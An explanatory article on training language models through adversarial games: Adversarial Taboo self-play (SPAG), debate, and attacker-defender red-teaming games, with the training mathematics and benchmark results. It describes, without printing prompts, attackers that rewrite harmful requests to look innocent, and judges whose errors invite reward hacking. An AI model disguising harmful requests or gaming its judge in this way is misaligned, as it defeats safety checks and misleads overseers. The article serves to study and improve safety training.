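# Adversarial language games for training language models: Adversarial Taboo, debate and red-teaming games between attacker and defender

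## What is an adversarial language game, and how does a model learn from one?

An adversarial language game is a conversation in which players with conflicting goals compete using ordinary sentences. Researchers use these games to train large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which write text piece by piece from learned probabilities. Two models, or two copies of one, take opposing roles. A judge decides the outcome, and a training procedure then makes the winner's replies more likely and the loser's less likely. *Adversarial Language Games for Advanced Natural Language Intelligence* (Yao, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) described the general class and gave a word game, Adversarial Taboo, as an example. Two other kinds of game matter for training: debates in front of a judge, and red-teaming games, in which one model looks for prompts that make another misbehave.

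### One round of each game

In Adversarial Taboo, only the attacker knows the secret word. In Yao and colleagues' example, the word is "banana". The attacker asks for a fruit recommendation, the defender suggests an apple, and the attacker steers the conversation closer to bananas. The attacker wins if the defender says the word in conversation. The defender has one guess at the word and wins if it is right, so it has to keep giving sensible answers while working out what the questions have in common. A simple program can determine the outcome by searching the text for the word.

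In a debate, both players know more than the judge. In an example from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two debaters are asked where to go on holiday, and one answers Alaska and the other Bali. The human judge may prefer Bali until the first debater points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Each debater tries to win the verdict, which the judge gives to whichever one said the most useful true thing. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) creates the gap in knowledge by letting the debaters read a short story while the judge, itself a language model, sees only the passages they quote.

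A red-teaming round starts from a seed prompt, a plain request that may be harmful or harmless. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, give a matched pair of requests, one for a program that deletes government files and one for a program that reads public ones. In their game, Self-RedTeam, the attacker rewrites a harmful request to look innocent, or a harmless one to look suspicious, and must keep the original intent. The defender sees only the rewritten text. A classifier (a model trained to sort text into categories) then labels whether the prompt was harmful, whether the reply was harmful, and whether the reply was a refusal. The attacker tries to get a harmful reply or the refusal of a harmless request. Without the harmless seeds, a defender could win every round by refusing everything.

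### Where the idea comes from, and why it needs few new labels

Training language models through adversarial games follows the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program DeepMind presented in 2017 that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go by playing against itself, without any records of human games. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, name it as the inspiration for training language models on Adversarial Taboo. Yao and colleagues had improved their players by hand, one strategy at a time. Irving and colleagues had already compared debate to Go, with a human judge deciding the winner instead of the game's rules. A novice cannot tell whether a top Go program's move is good, but can watch two copies of the program play to the end and count the score.

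Automated red teaming began with attacks on a chatbot that did not learn from them. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to write test questions for the chatbot and a classifier to rate its replies. In *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained both the attacker and the defender, and called the setup the Red Teaming Game.

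Adversarial language games are attractive because they generate their own training data. Ordinary fine-tuning depends on people to write example answers or rate the model's own, whereas in a game the players write the conversations and the judge labels them. Cheng and colleagues draw their secret words from a list of 50,000 common ones, and each word can start many different conversations. Irving and colleagues observe that the difficulty also adjusts itself, since a beginner only has to beat another beginner, and each side's task gets harder as the other improves.

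These games still require human labour, but most of it comes before play starts. Arnesen and colleagues never told their debaters which answer was correct, but they first fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts and the debaters partly on transcripts of human debates. Ma and colleagues trained their judge on a dataset of safety preferences. "Without new human labels" is therefore accurate for the thousands of games played during training, but somewhat overstated for the whole procedure.

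### From a finished game to a change in the weights

A *policy* is a language model seen as a rule that gives a probability to each possible reply in a given situation. The notation $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ stands for the probability of reply $y$ to text $x$, where $\theta$ denotes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. One policy can play either side, because $x$ can contain a role instruction. Cheng and colleagues write the attacker as

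$$\mu_\theta(u \mid s) = \pi_\theta(u \mid f_{\text{attack}}(s)),$$

where $s$ is the state of the game (the secret word and the conversation so far), $u$ is the attacker's next utterance, and $f_{\text{attack}}$ is a template that adds the rules and the attacker's task. Another template, which withholds the secret word, turns the same weights into the defender $\nu_\theta$. A model that plays against a copy of itself in this way is in *self-play*.

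An *episode*, written $\tau$, is one complete game, from the secret word or seed prompt to the last utterance. A *reward* is the number a player receives for its play, and $R(\tau)$ is the attacker's total reward for the episode. The reward can be as simple as plus one for a win and minus one for a loss, or it can be graded. In *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), a language model scores each reply from 1 (a refusal or a safe redirection) to 5 (full compliance with the forbidden request), and the attacker's reward is the score minus one, divided by four.

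Learning from rewards instead of worked examples is reinforcement learning, and its basic tool here is the *policy gradient*. With the defender held fixed for the moment, the attacker's update follows

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \mu_\theta(u_t \mid s_{t-1})\right].$$

$J$ is the attacker's expected reward, $\mathbb{E}_\tau$ is an average over episodes, $T$ is the number of turns, and $u_t$ is what the attacker said at turn $t$ in state $s_{t-1}$. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \mu_\theta$ is the direction to move the weights to make this utterance more probable. The *advantage* $A_t$ is how much better the game went after the utterance than the attacker could expect from that position.

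Suppose an attacker wins 40% of games from some position, with rewards of plus and minus one and no draws. Its expected reward there is −0.2. If it wins this time, the advantage (actual reward minus expected reward) is 1.2, and the update makes the utterance it chose there more likely. If it loses, the advantage is −0.8, and the update makes that utterance less likely. Over many games, utterances that tend to precede wins gain probability, without anyone having to label which ones were good. The defender's update has the same form, using its own utterances and reward.

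Some methods instead train the model on pairs of replies. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one. Arnesen and colleagues sample two speeches for the same side of a debate, play each version out to the end, and use the judge's confidence in that side to set how strongly one speech is preferred to the other.

Reward alone would let a model drift towards any text that happens to win, including text that no person would write. The *KL penalty*, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, puts a price on drift. Training then maximises

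$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau)\right] - \beta \, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, often the model as it was before training, and $\beta$ sets the price. A reply that the trained model gives ten times as often as the reference model contributes log 10, about 2.3, before multiplication by $\beta$.

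Perez and colleagues added such a penalty to stop their attacker from settling on a single successful question. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, use it in their red-teaming game, AdvGame, to keep both players' text human-readable. They acknowledge that the method aims at robustness to natural-language attacks, and that attacks using strings of odd characters need another defence. In the self-play stage of Cheng and colleagues' training, the reference is the copy of the model that played the latest batch of games, so the penalty limits the size of each update more than the total change over training.

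### Zero-sum games and Nash equilibrium

A game is *zero-sum* when one player's gain always equals the other's loss, so that the attacker's reward and the defender's add up to zero in every episode. One number then describes the whole contest. Let $J(\mu, \nu)$ be the attacker's expected reward when attacker policy $\mu$ meets defender policy $\nu$. The *min-max objective* is

$$\max_{\mu} \min_{\nu} J(\mu, \nu).$$

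The attacker looks for the policy that does best, assuming the defender makes the best reply to it. Liu and colleagues state the same objective in terms of the defender's reward, which only swaps "max" and "min".

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of policies $(\mu^*, \nu^*)$ such that neither player can gain by changing only its own. In a zero-sum game this means that, for every other $\mu$ and $\nu$,

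$$J(\mu, \nu^*) \le J(\mu^*, \nu^*) \le J(\mu^*, \nu).$$

The left-hand condition means that no other attacker does better against $\nu^*$, and the right-hand condition means that no other defender holds $\mu^*$ to a lower reward. In rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move a third of the time at equilibrium, because an opponent can exploit a player who favours rock by playing paper.

The same example shows why training may not converge. A learner that adapts only to its current opponent can go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Irving and colleagues worried that something similar could happen in debate, where the debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to answer dishonest arguments, and then lose to them. They hoped, among other things, that debate training would be stable, but they had not proved it.

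Some of these games are not zero-sum. Paulus and colleagues give each player its own reward, because an attacker that wins whenever the defender loses could win by making the defender produce gibberish. Self-RedTeam is partly zero-sum. It scores harm and refusal as exact opposites, but it also gives the attacker a bonus for faithfulness (keeping the intent of the seed prompt) and both players a bonus for a correctly formatted answer. The definition of Nash equilibrium still applies to these games, with each player comparing policies by its own reward.

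### The choices on which the methods differ

The designer of such a game has to decide who judges, whether the two roles share weights, when games are played relative to the updates, and how many opponents each player faces.

| Game | Judge | Weights | Training | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Taboo, as trained by Cheng and colleagues | Text-matching rule | One set | Offline | Copy of itself |
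| Debate, as trained by Arnesen and colleagues | Language model | One set | Offline, repeated | Copy of itself |
| Red Teaming Game | Trained toxicity model | Separate | Online | Population |
| Self-RedTeam | Classifier | One set | Online | Copy of itself |
| AdvGame | Language model comparing pairs | Two sets | Online | One current opponent |

Sharing weights between attacker and defender saves memory and lets each role draw on what the other has learned. Paulus and colleagues object that a model that can write harmful attacks under one instruction is unsafe to deploy under another. *MAGIC* (2026) also keeps two separate models, and first trains the attacker on example attacks because an untrained attacker is a poor opponent.

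*Online* training updates a model on games that the current policies have just played, while *offline* training uses a stored batch from an earlier copy. Cheng and colleagues chose offline training because generating long conversations before every update is slow. To correct for the mismatch, they weight each stored utterance by the ratio of its probability under the new model to its probability under the old one. This correction works only while the two models remain close, and the stored games still show the mistakes of an earlier version of the opponent. Liu and colleagues generate fresh games despite the extra computation, so that an attack stops earning reward as soon as the defender learns to handle it. AdvGame is nearly online, but slow-moving averages of the two models write the text on which the current ones train.

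Most of these methods use one opponent at a time. Ma and colleagues store earlier policies for each role and draw opponents from that *population*, which gives some protection against the circling described above. *GPT-Red* (2026) used a single defender in preliminary runs, then trained the attacker at the same time as a collection of different defenders, which made its attacks more varied.

### The outcome is worth only as much as the judge

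The mathematics above takes the reward as given. Training pushes the players towards whatever the judge rewards, so if the judge is faulty, any equilibrium they reach belongs to a different game from the one intended.

Word games are appealing in large part because fixed rules can judge them, and rules are harder to fool than any other kind of judge. But a rule covers only what its designer can spell out. Even Adversarial Taboo, the simplest of the three games, needs some learned judgement. A defender could avoid the secret word for ever by talking nonsense, so Yao and colleagues' judge also uses two trained language models to check that each sentence is fluent and relevant.

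Perez and colleagues consider a classifier's false alarms tolerable, because a person can check the flagged cases afterwards, but missed harms worse, because they go unnoticed. Both errors become more serious in training, because the attacker is rewarded for every false alarm it provokes and the defender isn't penalized for harmful replies that the classifier misses. Raising the score without doing what it was supposed to measure is called *reward hacking*.

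Language models have their own weaknesses as judges. Before fine-tuning, the model that Arnesen and colleagues chose as judge agreed with a lone advocate 72% of the time, although the advocate argued for the correct answer only half the time. Paulus and colleagues distrust single scores because a language model does not apply them consistently across contexts. Instead, their judge picks the better of two replies, which removes the need for a consistent scale, but it can still pick the wrong one.

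Liu and colleagues tested for reward hacking by training against one classifier and measuring safety with another from a different family, which also showed the gains. This is decent evidence against overfitting to a single judge, though both classifiers could still miss the same harms. Human judges can be unreliable too. Irving and colleagues point to belief bias, the habit of rating an argument by whether its conclusion already seems true, and leave open whether human judges are good enough for debate to work.

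## How is Adversarial Taboo played, and how is a model trained on it?

In the version of Adversarial Taboo that Cheng and colleagues use for training, the attacker receives a secret word and speaks first. A turn is one utterance from each player. The attacker may talk about anything, including topics closely related to the word, but loses if it says the word itself. The defender loses if it says the word in conversation. It also has one guess, which it must phrase as "I know the word! It is" followed by the word. The defender wins if the guess is right and loses if it is wrong. If none of this happens within the turn limit, the game is a tie.

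Suppose the word is "umbrella", and the attacker opens by asking what people should take with them on a grey morning. The defender suggests a coat. The attacker remarks that a coat leaves your face wet in a downpour, and wins when the defender agrees that an umbrella would help.

In a second game with the same opening, both remarks concern rain and something people carry, so the defender announces "umbrella" with the formula and wins. A wrong guess, such as "raincoat", would have lost the game.

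In a third game, the attacker is more careful. It talks about autumn, then Scottish holidays, then wet dogs, and the defender replies without needing to say the word or getting close enough to guess it. The game ends in a tie after five turns.

The original rules, by Yao and colleagues, were more lenient toward the defender. A wrong guess used up the defender's only guess, but the game continued. A defender that had not guessed by the last turn had to guess then, and the game was a tie if that guess was wrong. Under the later rules, a wrong guess loses the game. If a win counts as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, a defender that guesses correctly with probability $p$ has an expected score of $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$, so guessing is better than a certain tie only when $p$ is above one half.

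A hint strong enough to make the defender say the word also tends to reveal it. Yao and colleagues measured this with simple question-answering programs as players. When the defender answered everything and never guessed, an attacker that asked direct questions about the word won 99.5% of games. When the defender could guess whenever it was confident, the same attacker won 39.7% and lost 59.9%. The attacker's win rate rose to 70.8% when it asked about related things instead, then fell to 55.7% when the defender withheld its most likely answer. Native English speakers who knew the rules also often lost as defenders. In 50 games against a program that only picked posts from Reddit, they unknowingly said the word in 23 and guessed it in 5.

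### A judge that only searches text

A program can apply these rules without making subjective judgments. Cheng and colleagues list the forms of each secret word (its plural, and endings such as "-ing" and "-ed") and search every utterance for them. The attacker breaks the rules by using any of these forms, and the defender loses by using one in ordinary talk. If the defender uses the guessing formula, the program checks the word that follows it. The defender is supposed to lose by saying the word unawares, but the program can't test for awareness, so a defender that works out the answer and asks "is it an umbrella?" also loses.

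In some sample games, the judge handled closely related words imperfectly. In a game with "vaccine" as the secret word, the defender said "vaccination", which the judge let pass, and then won by guessing "vaccine". In another, the judge accepted "rays" for "ray".

A bigger gap is that this judge, unlike the one in the original game, does not check whether the players are holding a sensible conversation. In one sample game, where the word was "panda", the defender asked for more clues twice and then guessed correctly, without having said anything that could have contained the word. A defender can therefore win by stalling until the clues are obvious, though stalling until the turns run out earns only a tie.

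### From a conversation to a Markov game

Cheng and colleagues call their training method SPAG, for Self-Playing Adversarial language Game. They treat Adversarial Taboo as a two-player zero-sum *Markov game*, a game in which the current state contains everything that bears on what can happen next. It has four ingredients:

- **States.** The game starts at $s_0 = (w)$, where $w$ is the secret word. After the attacker's utterance $u_t$ the state is $s'_t = (w, u_1, v_1, \dots, u_t)$, and after the defender's reply $v_t$ it is $s_t = (w, u_1, v_1, \dots, u_t, v_t)$.
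- **Actions.** Either player can produce any string of text.
- **Transitions.** The new utterance goes on the end of the conversation.
- **Rewards.** Each utterance earns a number, and the defender's numbers are the attacker's with the sign reversed.

Chance enters only through the choice of word and the players' own sampling, so the probability of a whole episode is

$$P(\tau) = P(w)\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu(u_t \mid s_{t-1})\,\nu(v_t \mid s'_t).$$

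The state includes the secret word even on the defender's turn, but the defender's template leaves it out. The attacker's and defender's templates are otherwise similar, and both contain the rules, the turn limit, the conversation so far and a request for the next reply. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4, a far stronger model, rewrite the templates in eight wordings so that the trained model's play would not depend on one phrasing.

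### Learning the rules by imitating GPT-4

Cheng and colleagues trained Meta's LLaMA-2-7B, which has 7 billion weights, and the Chinese company Baichuan's Baichuan-2-13B, which has 13 billion. Neither model could reliably follow the rules from a template alone, so the researchers first trained both to imitate a better player.

GPT-4 played both sides of one game for each of the 30,000 most frequent words on the list, with a turn limit drawn at random between three and eight. The researchers then separated the games by winner and trained each model to reproduce the winner's utterances. For the games that the attacker won, the loss (the quantity that training makes as small as possible) is

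$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{attack}}_{\text{im}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta\big(u_t \mid f_{\text{attack}}(s_{t-1})\big)\right] + \beta_1\,\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right].$$

The first term falls as the model assigns higher probability to GPT-4's winning lines. The second is the KL penalty, with the original model as the reference and $\beta_1 = 0.1$. The paper prints this term with the opposite sign, which would reward drift from the original model and is presumably a misprint. The defender's loss has the same form, and the two losses have equal weight. Apart from the selection of winners, this stage is ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

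### Self-play by a frozen copy

Self-play then runs in rounds, which the paper calls epochs. At the start of each round, SPAG freezes a copy of the current model, written $\pi_{\bar\theta}$. The frozen copy plays both roles in one game per word, with at most five turns each game. The words are the 50,000 most frequent in a large collection of American English, minus very common ones such as "the", which carry little meaning.

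The text-matching program decides each game. SPAG drops the ties and stores the attacker's wins and the defender's wins in separate sets. The live model, which played none of the games, then makes one pass through both sets, learning the winner's lines from each game. The next round begins with a copy of the updated model. Cheng and colleagues ran three rounds, or roughly 150,000 games for each model, on 32 Nvidia A100 chips.

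### Dividing a win among the turns

A win is worth 1 to the attacker, a loss −1 and a tie 0, but the update needs a number for each utterance. Cheng and colleagues assume that later utterances matter more, because they are closer to the slip or the guess that settles the game. They make each turn's reward $\gamma$ times the next one's, with the decay $\gamma$ set to 0.8. An appendix gives the attacker's reward at turn $t$ of a win that took $T$ turns as

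$$r(s_{t-1}, u_t) = \frac{(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{T-t}}{1-\gamma^{T+1}}.$$

The defender's reward at the same turn is the negative of this, and both signs flip when the defender wins.

When the attacker wins in three turns, the denominator is $1 - 0.8^4 = 0.5904$ and the three rewards add up to 0.827. According to the same appendix, they must add up to 1, so the printed exponent appears to be off by one. The rewards add up to 1 if the denominator is $1-\gamma^{T} = 1 - 0.8^3 = 0.488$.

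| Turn | Numerator | Reward as printed | Reward with a total of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.128 | 0.217 | 0.262 |
| 2 | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.160 | 0.271 | 0.328 |
| 3 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.200 | 0.339 | 0.410 |
| Total | 0.488 | 0.827 | 1.000 |

Within a game, credit depends only on an utterance's position, so a poor last line gets more than a good first one. Quick wins also give more credit per utterance. Under the corrected formula, the only line of a one-turn win gets 1, whereas the last line of a five-turn win gets 0.30 and its first line 0.12. Cheng and colleagues point out that this encourages brevity, and over the three rounds their games came to have fewer turns and shorter utterances.

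### The SPAG loss

The full loss for a round of self-play is

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPAG}}(\pi_\theta) = {} & -\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{T}^{\text{attack}}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\mu_\theta(u_t \mid s_{t-1})}{\mu_{\bar\theta}(u_t \mid s_{t-1})}\,\hat{A}^{\mu}_t - \beta_2\,\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_\theta \| \pi_{\bar\theta}\right]\right] \\
& -\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{T}^{\text{defend}}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\nu_\theta(v_t \mid s'_t)}{\nu_{\bar\theta}(v_t \mid s'_t)}\,\hat{A}^{\nu}_t - \beta_2\,\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_\theta \| \pi_{\bar\theta}\right]\right] \\
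& -\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{SFT}}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].
\end{aligned}$$

The first line covers the attacker's utterances in games the attacker won ($\mathcal{T}^{\text{attack}}$), and the second covers the defender's utterances in games the defender won ($\mathcal{T}^{\text{defend}}$). Each line averages over its own set, so the two roles get equal weight even if one wins far more often.

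The **ratio** corrects for learning from stored games. It is the live model's probability for a line divided by the frozen copy's, so if the frozen copy gave the line probability 0.010 and the live model now gives it 0.012, the ratio is 1.2. At the start of a round every ratio is 1. The correction is partial because it leaves out the change in the live model's chance of reaching this point in the conversation. A full correction would also multiply in the ratios for all of the player's earlier lines.

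**The KL term.** The reference model here is the frozen copy, and the price is $\beta_2 = 0.2$.

**The advantage.** The usual estimate would be

$$\hat{A}^{\mu}_t = r(s_{t-1}, u_t) + V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1}),$$

where $V(s)$ is the reward that the attacker can still expect from state $s$. Cheng and colleagues set $V$ to zero everywhere, arguing that a model playing itself is evenly matched, so each utterance's advantage is simply its reward. This is a crude approximation. A defender that has heard three clear clues is close to winning, however equal the players are in skill, and the same model may find one role easier than the other. The researchers themselves list better estimates of $V$, for instance by searching ahead through possible continuations, among the things they have not tried.

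$\mathcal{D}_{\text{SFT}}$ is Alpaca, a public dataset of 52,000 instructions with answers generated by GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. The last term, with weight $\alpha = 0.5$, trains the model to reproduce those answers so that it stays useful for tasks other than Taboo.

### Why only the winners' lines count

Cheng and colleagues first derived the two game terms for all episodes, won or lost. A loser's utterances would then have negative advantages, and the update would make them less likely. But negative advantages made training unstable and damaged the models' general command of language. The paper doesn't explain why. One plausible reason is that raising a sentence's probability moves the model towards that sentence, whereas lowering it doesn't specify what should replace the sentence, and the replacement could be broken text. To address this, the researchers borrowed from Reinforced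 Self-Training, an existing method that keeps only samples whose reward is above a threshold, and set the threshold at zero.

With this filter, every advantage in the loss is positive. At the first step of a round, when all the ratios are 1, the game terms push the model in the same direction as a weighted version of the imitation stage would, except that the model now copies its own winning lines instead of GPT-4's. The game is still adversarial, because a line counts as good only if it beat an opponent, but the training is gentler than the min-max objective the paper starts from.

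Training only on the winner's lines also loses information. When a defender says the target word by mistake, training makes the attacker's lines more likely but does not directly make the mistake less likely. Such mistakes become rarer only as training on games the defender won makes better replies more likely. Training also reinforces every line the attacker wrote in a game it won, even when those lines did little to cause the defender's mistake.

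### How much of this is self-play

SPAG was modeled on AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play, but it is closer to the original AlphaGo, which learned from human experts' games before it played against itself. Each model learns to play from 30,000 games supplied by GPT-4, and every round of training includes answers from GPT-3. Only the self-play games and the verdicts on them are produced without GPT-4 or GPT-3.

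GPT-4's influence probably lasts beyond the imitation stage, because training only on the model's own winning lines can strengthen only lines that it already sometimes produces. In a sample game between two copies of GPT-4, the attacker describes the word more and more exactly and then asks the defender to name it, which practically gives the defender the win. The imitation-trained LLaMA model lost the "panda" game in the same way. In one sample after three rounds of self-play, the attacker is subtler and asks about events in the solar system until the defender mentions an eclipse. In another sample from the same stage, the attacker repeats almost the same question about sunlight until the defender guesses "rays". The published samples are too few to tell how much self-play changed the attacker's style.

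Fewer GPT-4 games might have been enough, since Cheng and colleagues found that imitation improved reasoning little beyond about 5,000 games. They report no run without imitation training, so their results don't show whether SPAG could start from a model that hasn't had it. The fair baseline for self-play is the imitation-trained model, because the raw model had not learned from GPT-4.

Later work has tried to do without the teacher's games. *SPIRAL* (2025) uses no human data and trains models against continually updated copies of themselves on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (poker with a three-card deck) and a simple negotiation game. Tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker allow only a few legal moves at a time, so a model probably needs much less teaching to play them properly than to hold an open conversation around a forbidden word.

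## Does practice at winning games carry over to reasoning?

Cheng and colleagues trained models on Adversarial Taboo, hoping to improve their general reasoning. They tested each model on eight benchmarks (standard sets of questions with known answers) covering school science, logic puzzles, common sense and following a conversation. One benchmark, MMLU, consists of exam questions from many subjects and measures knowledge more than reasoning. Their summary score is the geometric mean, the eighth root of the product of the eight scores.

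After imitation and three rounds of self-play, the mean had risen from 49.17 to 52.58 on LLaMA-2-7B and from 54.21 to 56.75 on Baichuan-2-13B. These gains are modest, and the 2024 experiment used models that were small for the time and are now old. Baichuan's MMLU score fell from 59.00 to 57.75, with about half of the drop occurring during imitation, before self-play began.

The models got better at the game with every round of self-play, as measured by their win rate against GPT-4. Cheng and colleagues had each version play GPT-4 on 168 everyday words, twice per word so that each side attacked once. They counted a tie as half a win and left out games in which a player broke the rules. They report the win rates only in a plot, without numbers.

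### How much of the gain came from self-play?

Each round of SPAG includes Alpaca's instruction data, so the fair comparison for the first round is the imitation-trained model after a training pass on Alpaca alone.

| Training | LLaMA-2-7B | Baichuan-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.17 | 54.21 |
| Alpaca only, best of three passes | 50.82 | 53.68 |
| Imitation of GPT-4's games | 50.22 | 55.45 |
| Imitation, then Alpaca | 51.20 | 55.80 |
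| Imitation, then one round of SPAG | 51.69 | 56.09 |
| Two rounds | 52.19 | 56.52 |
| Three rounds | 52.58 | 56.75 |

In this comparison, the first round of self-play added 0.49 points on LLaMA and 0.29 on Baichuan. Imitation and instruction data, without self-play, account for about 60% of the total gain on each model (2.03 of 3.41 points on LLaMA and 1.59 of 2.54 on Baichuan).

The tables give one score per model, with no error bars or repeated training runs. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Averaging over eight tests and comparing two models on the same questions both reduce the error, so a gap of half a point could be real. The direction of the results is fairly consistent. After one round of SPAG, LLaMA beat its control on all eight benchmarks, and Baichuan beat its control on six, with one tie and one loss.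 But each model's eight scores come from the same training run, so one lucky run could raise most of them.

The second and third rounds added 0.89 points on LLaMA and 0.66 on Baichuan. These gains have no matching control, because the imitation-trained models never got a second and third pass through Alpaca. Extra passes probably wouldn't have helped as much, since on the original models a third pass lowered LLaMA's score and each pass lowered Baichuan's.

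Prompting the original LLaMA to reason step by step takes far less compute than SPAG training, but it led to a higher score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult mixed tasks. The prompt raised the score from 32.48 to 38.73, while three rounds of SPAG raised it to 34.94. The prompt helped less on other benchmarks, and the model's overall mean with it was 50.05.

### Did the game have to be a contest?

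Cheng and colleagues also trained LLaMA on two guessing games without an adversary. In 20 Questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. In Guess My City, the hidden answer is a city, and the guesser may also ask open questions. The model scored 46.43 after imitating GPT-4's play in 20 Questions, 49.46 after Guess My City, and 50.22 after Adversarial Taboo. The researchers took this as evidence that the adversarial setup matters.

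The results of the self-play stage are less clear-cut. One round raised the 20 Questions model's score by 1.36 points, almost as much as the 1.47 points that the first round of Taboo added, but lowered the Guess My City model's score by 0.68. Some of the improvement at 20 Questions may have been recovery from the damage that imitation had done. The games also differ in more than whether the players compete. Taboo covered 50,000 words, while the other two games were limited to objects or cities and had only 10,000 games of self-play each. Cheng and colleagues attribute Guess My City's poor result to its narrow topic.

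About a third of the gap between imitating 20 Questions and imitating Taboo comes from MMLU, where the 20 Questions model scored 36.93 and the original model 45.80. One pass through Alpaca caused a similar drop, to 35.17, and a second pass brought the score back to 44.17. The model seems more likely to have temporarily changed how it answered multiple-choice questions, since it is hard to believe that it forgot and relearned that much in two passes.

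### Later games with checkable outcomes

The main follow-ups used other games, so they test the general idea rather than replicate the Taboo result. *SPIRAL* trained models through online self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and negotiation, which took about 25 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips for a model with 4 billion weights. It tested the models on eight benchmarks, mostly competition mathematics, with some graduate-level science and general knowledge. As a control, it trained the same starting models to imitate 25,000 winning games played by Qwen3-32B, a larger model from Alibaba.

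| Starting model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

These gains are much larger than SPAG's, and every model's average score was higher after self-play than after imitating a stronger player. But the large gains are all on *base* models, which have learned to continue text but have little or no training in answering questions. The last two models in the table, which already had such training, gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. For the two Qwen base models, imitation alone produced more than half of the improvement.

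In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) took Qwen3-4B, a model already trained in reasoning, and trained it further by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game. They compared each result with the average for the same role, so that a player wasn't rewarded simply for having the easier side. Its score on seven benchmarks, when tested alone, rose from 60.74 to 62.79, a little below the 63.75 of a SPIRAL model they used for comparison.

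The gains were larger when Yuan and colleagues used the model in systems where several copies discuss a question. The average score rose from 72.45 to 75.96 in a debate system and from 79.14 to 82.15 in a cooperative one, beating SPIRAL in both. Their most striking result, a 10-point rise on the AIME mathematics competition, amounts to three more problems out of 30.

Self-play carried over even without competition. A model trained only on Hanabi, a cooperative game, scored 81.54 in the cooperative system, the same as one trained only on poker. In the debate system it scored 73.70, against 74.54 for poker and 75.01 for tic-tac-toe, so competition may have helped a little with debating.

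*Vision-Zero* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to models that read images as well as text. Four "civilians" see a picture, a "spy" sees a blank one, and each player gives clues about the picture. The civilians then vote on who the spy is. Training alternates between the clue stage and the voting stage. In the clue stage, the spy and the civilians have opposed rewards based on the votes. In the voting stage, a civilian earns a reward for naming the spy. The average over six reasoning and mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.1 to 44.3 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained on computer-generated scenes, from 34.7 to 36.5 for InternVL3-8B, and from 45.8 to 47.4 for InternVL3-14B.

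As a control, Wang and colleagues trained the two InternVL models for the same number of steps on mathematics questions with known answers. These versions averaged only 35.2 and 45.4, so the game worked better than direct practice in mathematics. On the 14-billion-weight model, though, most of the gap came from one logic benchmark, where the mathematics-trained version dropped from 51.6 to 45.2. Without that benchmark, it averages 45.5, against 46.3 for the game-trained model.

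They also trained Qwen on each half of the game separately. On the same logic benchmark, the full method scored 2 points higher than training only the clue-givers and 1 point higher than training only the voters. Training only the clue-givers worked least well because their reward depends on the votes, and poor voters can't tell a good clue from a bad one.

By 2026 some researchers were looking for better games or better rewards. *GIFT* (2026) criticises earlier studies for using too few kinds of game, and *GameSmith* (2026) generates new zero-sum games for self-play. *Stratagem* (2026) argues that rewarding only wins and losses teaches models facts that are useless outside the game, such as "King beats Queen". Its method gives more credit to play whose reasoning looks general and adapts as the game develops, and the paper reports gains in mathematics, general reasoning and programming.

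The models trained in these experiments have at most 14 billion weights. It is not known whether games would add anything to a much larger model after the extensive reinforcement learning that such models now receive. The small gains on SPIRAL's already-trained models are a reason to doubt that they would.

### Reasoning habits, readable answers or longer thinking

Most of these researchers favour the explanation that play exercises habits of thought that are useful elsewhere. SPIRAL used GPT-4.1 to label the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. These figures show that the same habits appear in both places, but not that the habits came from the games or caused the higher scores, since a general improvement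 in the model could produce both careful case analysis and better accuracy.

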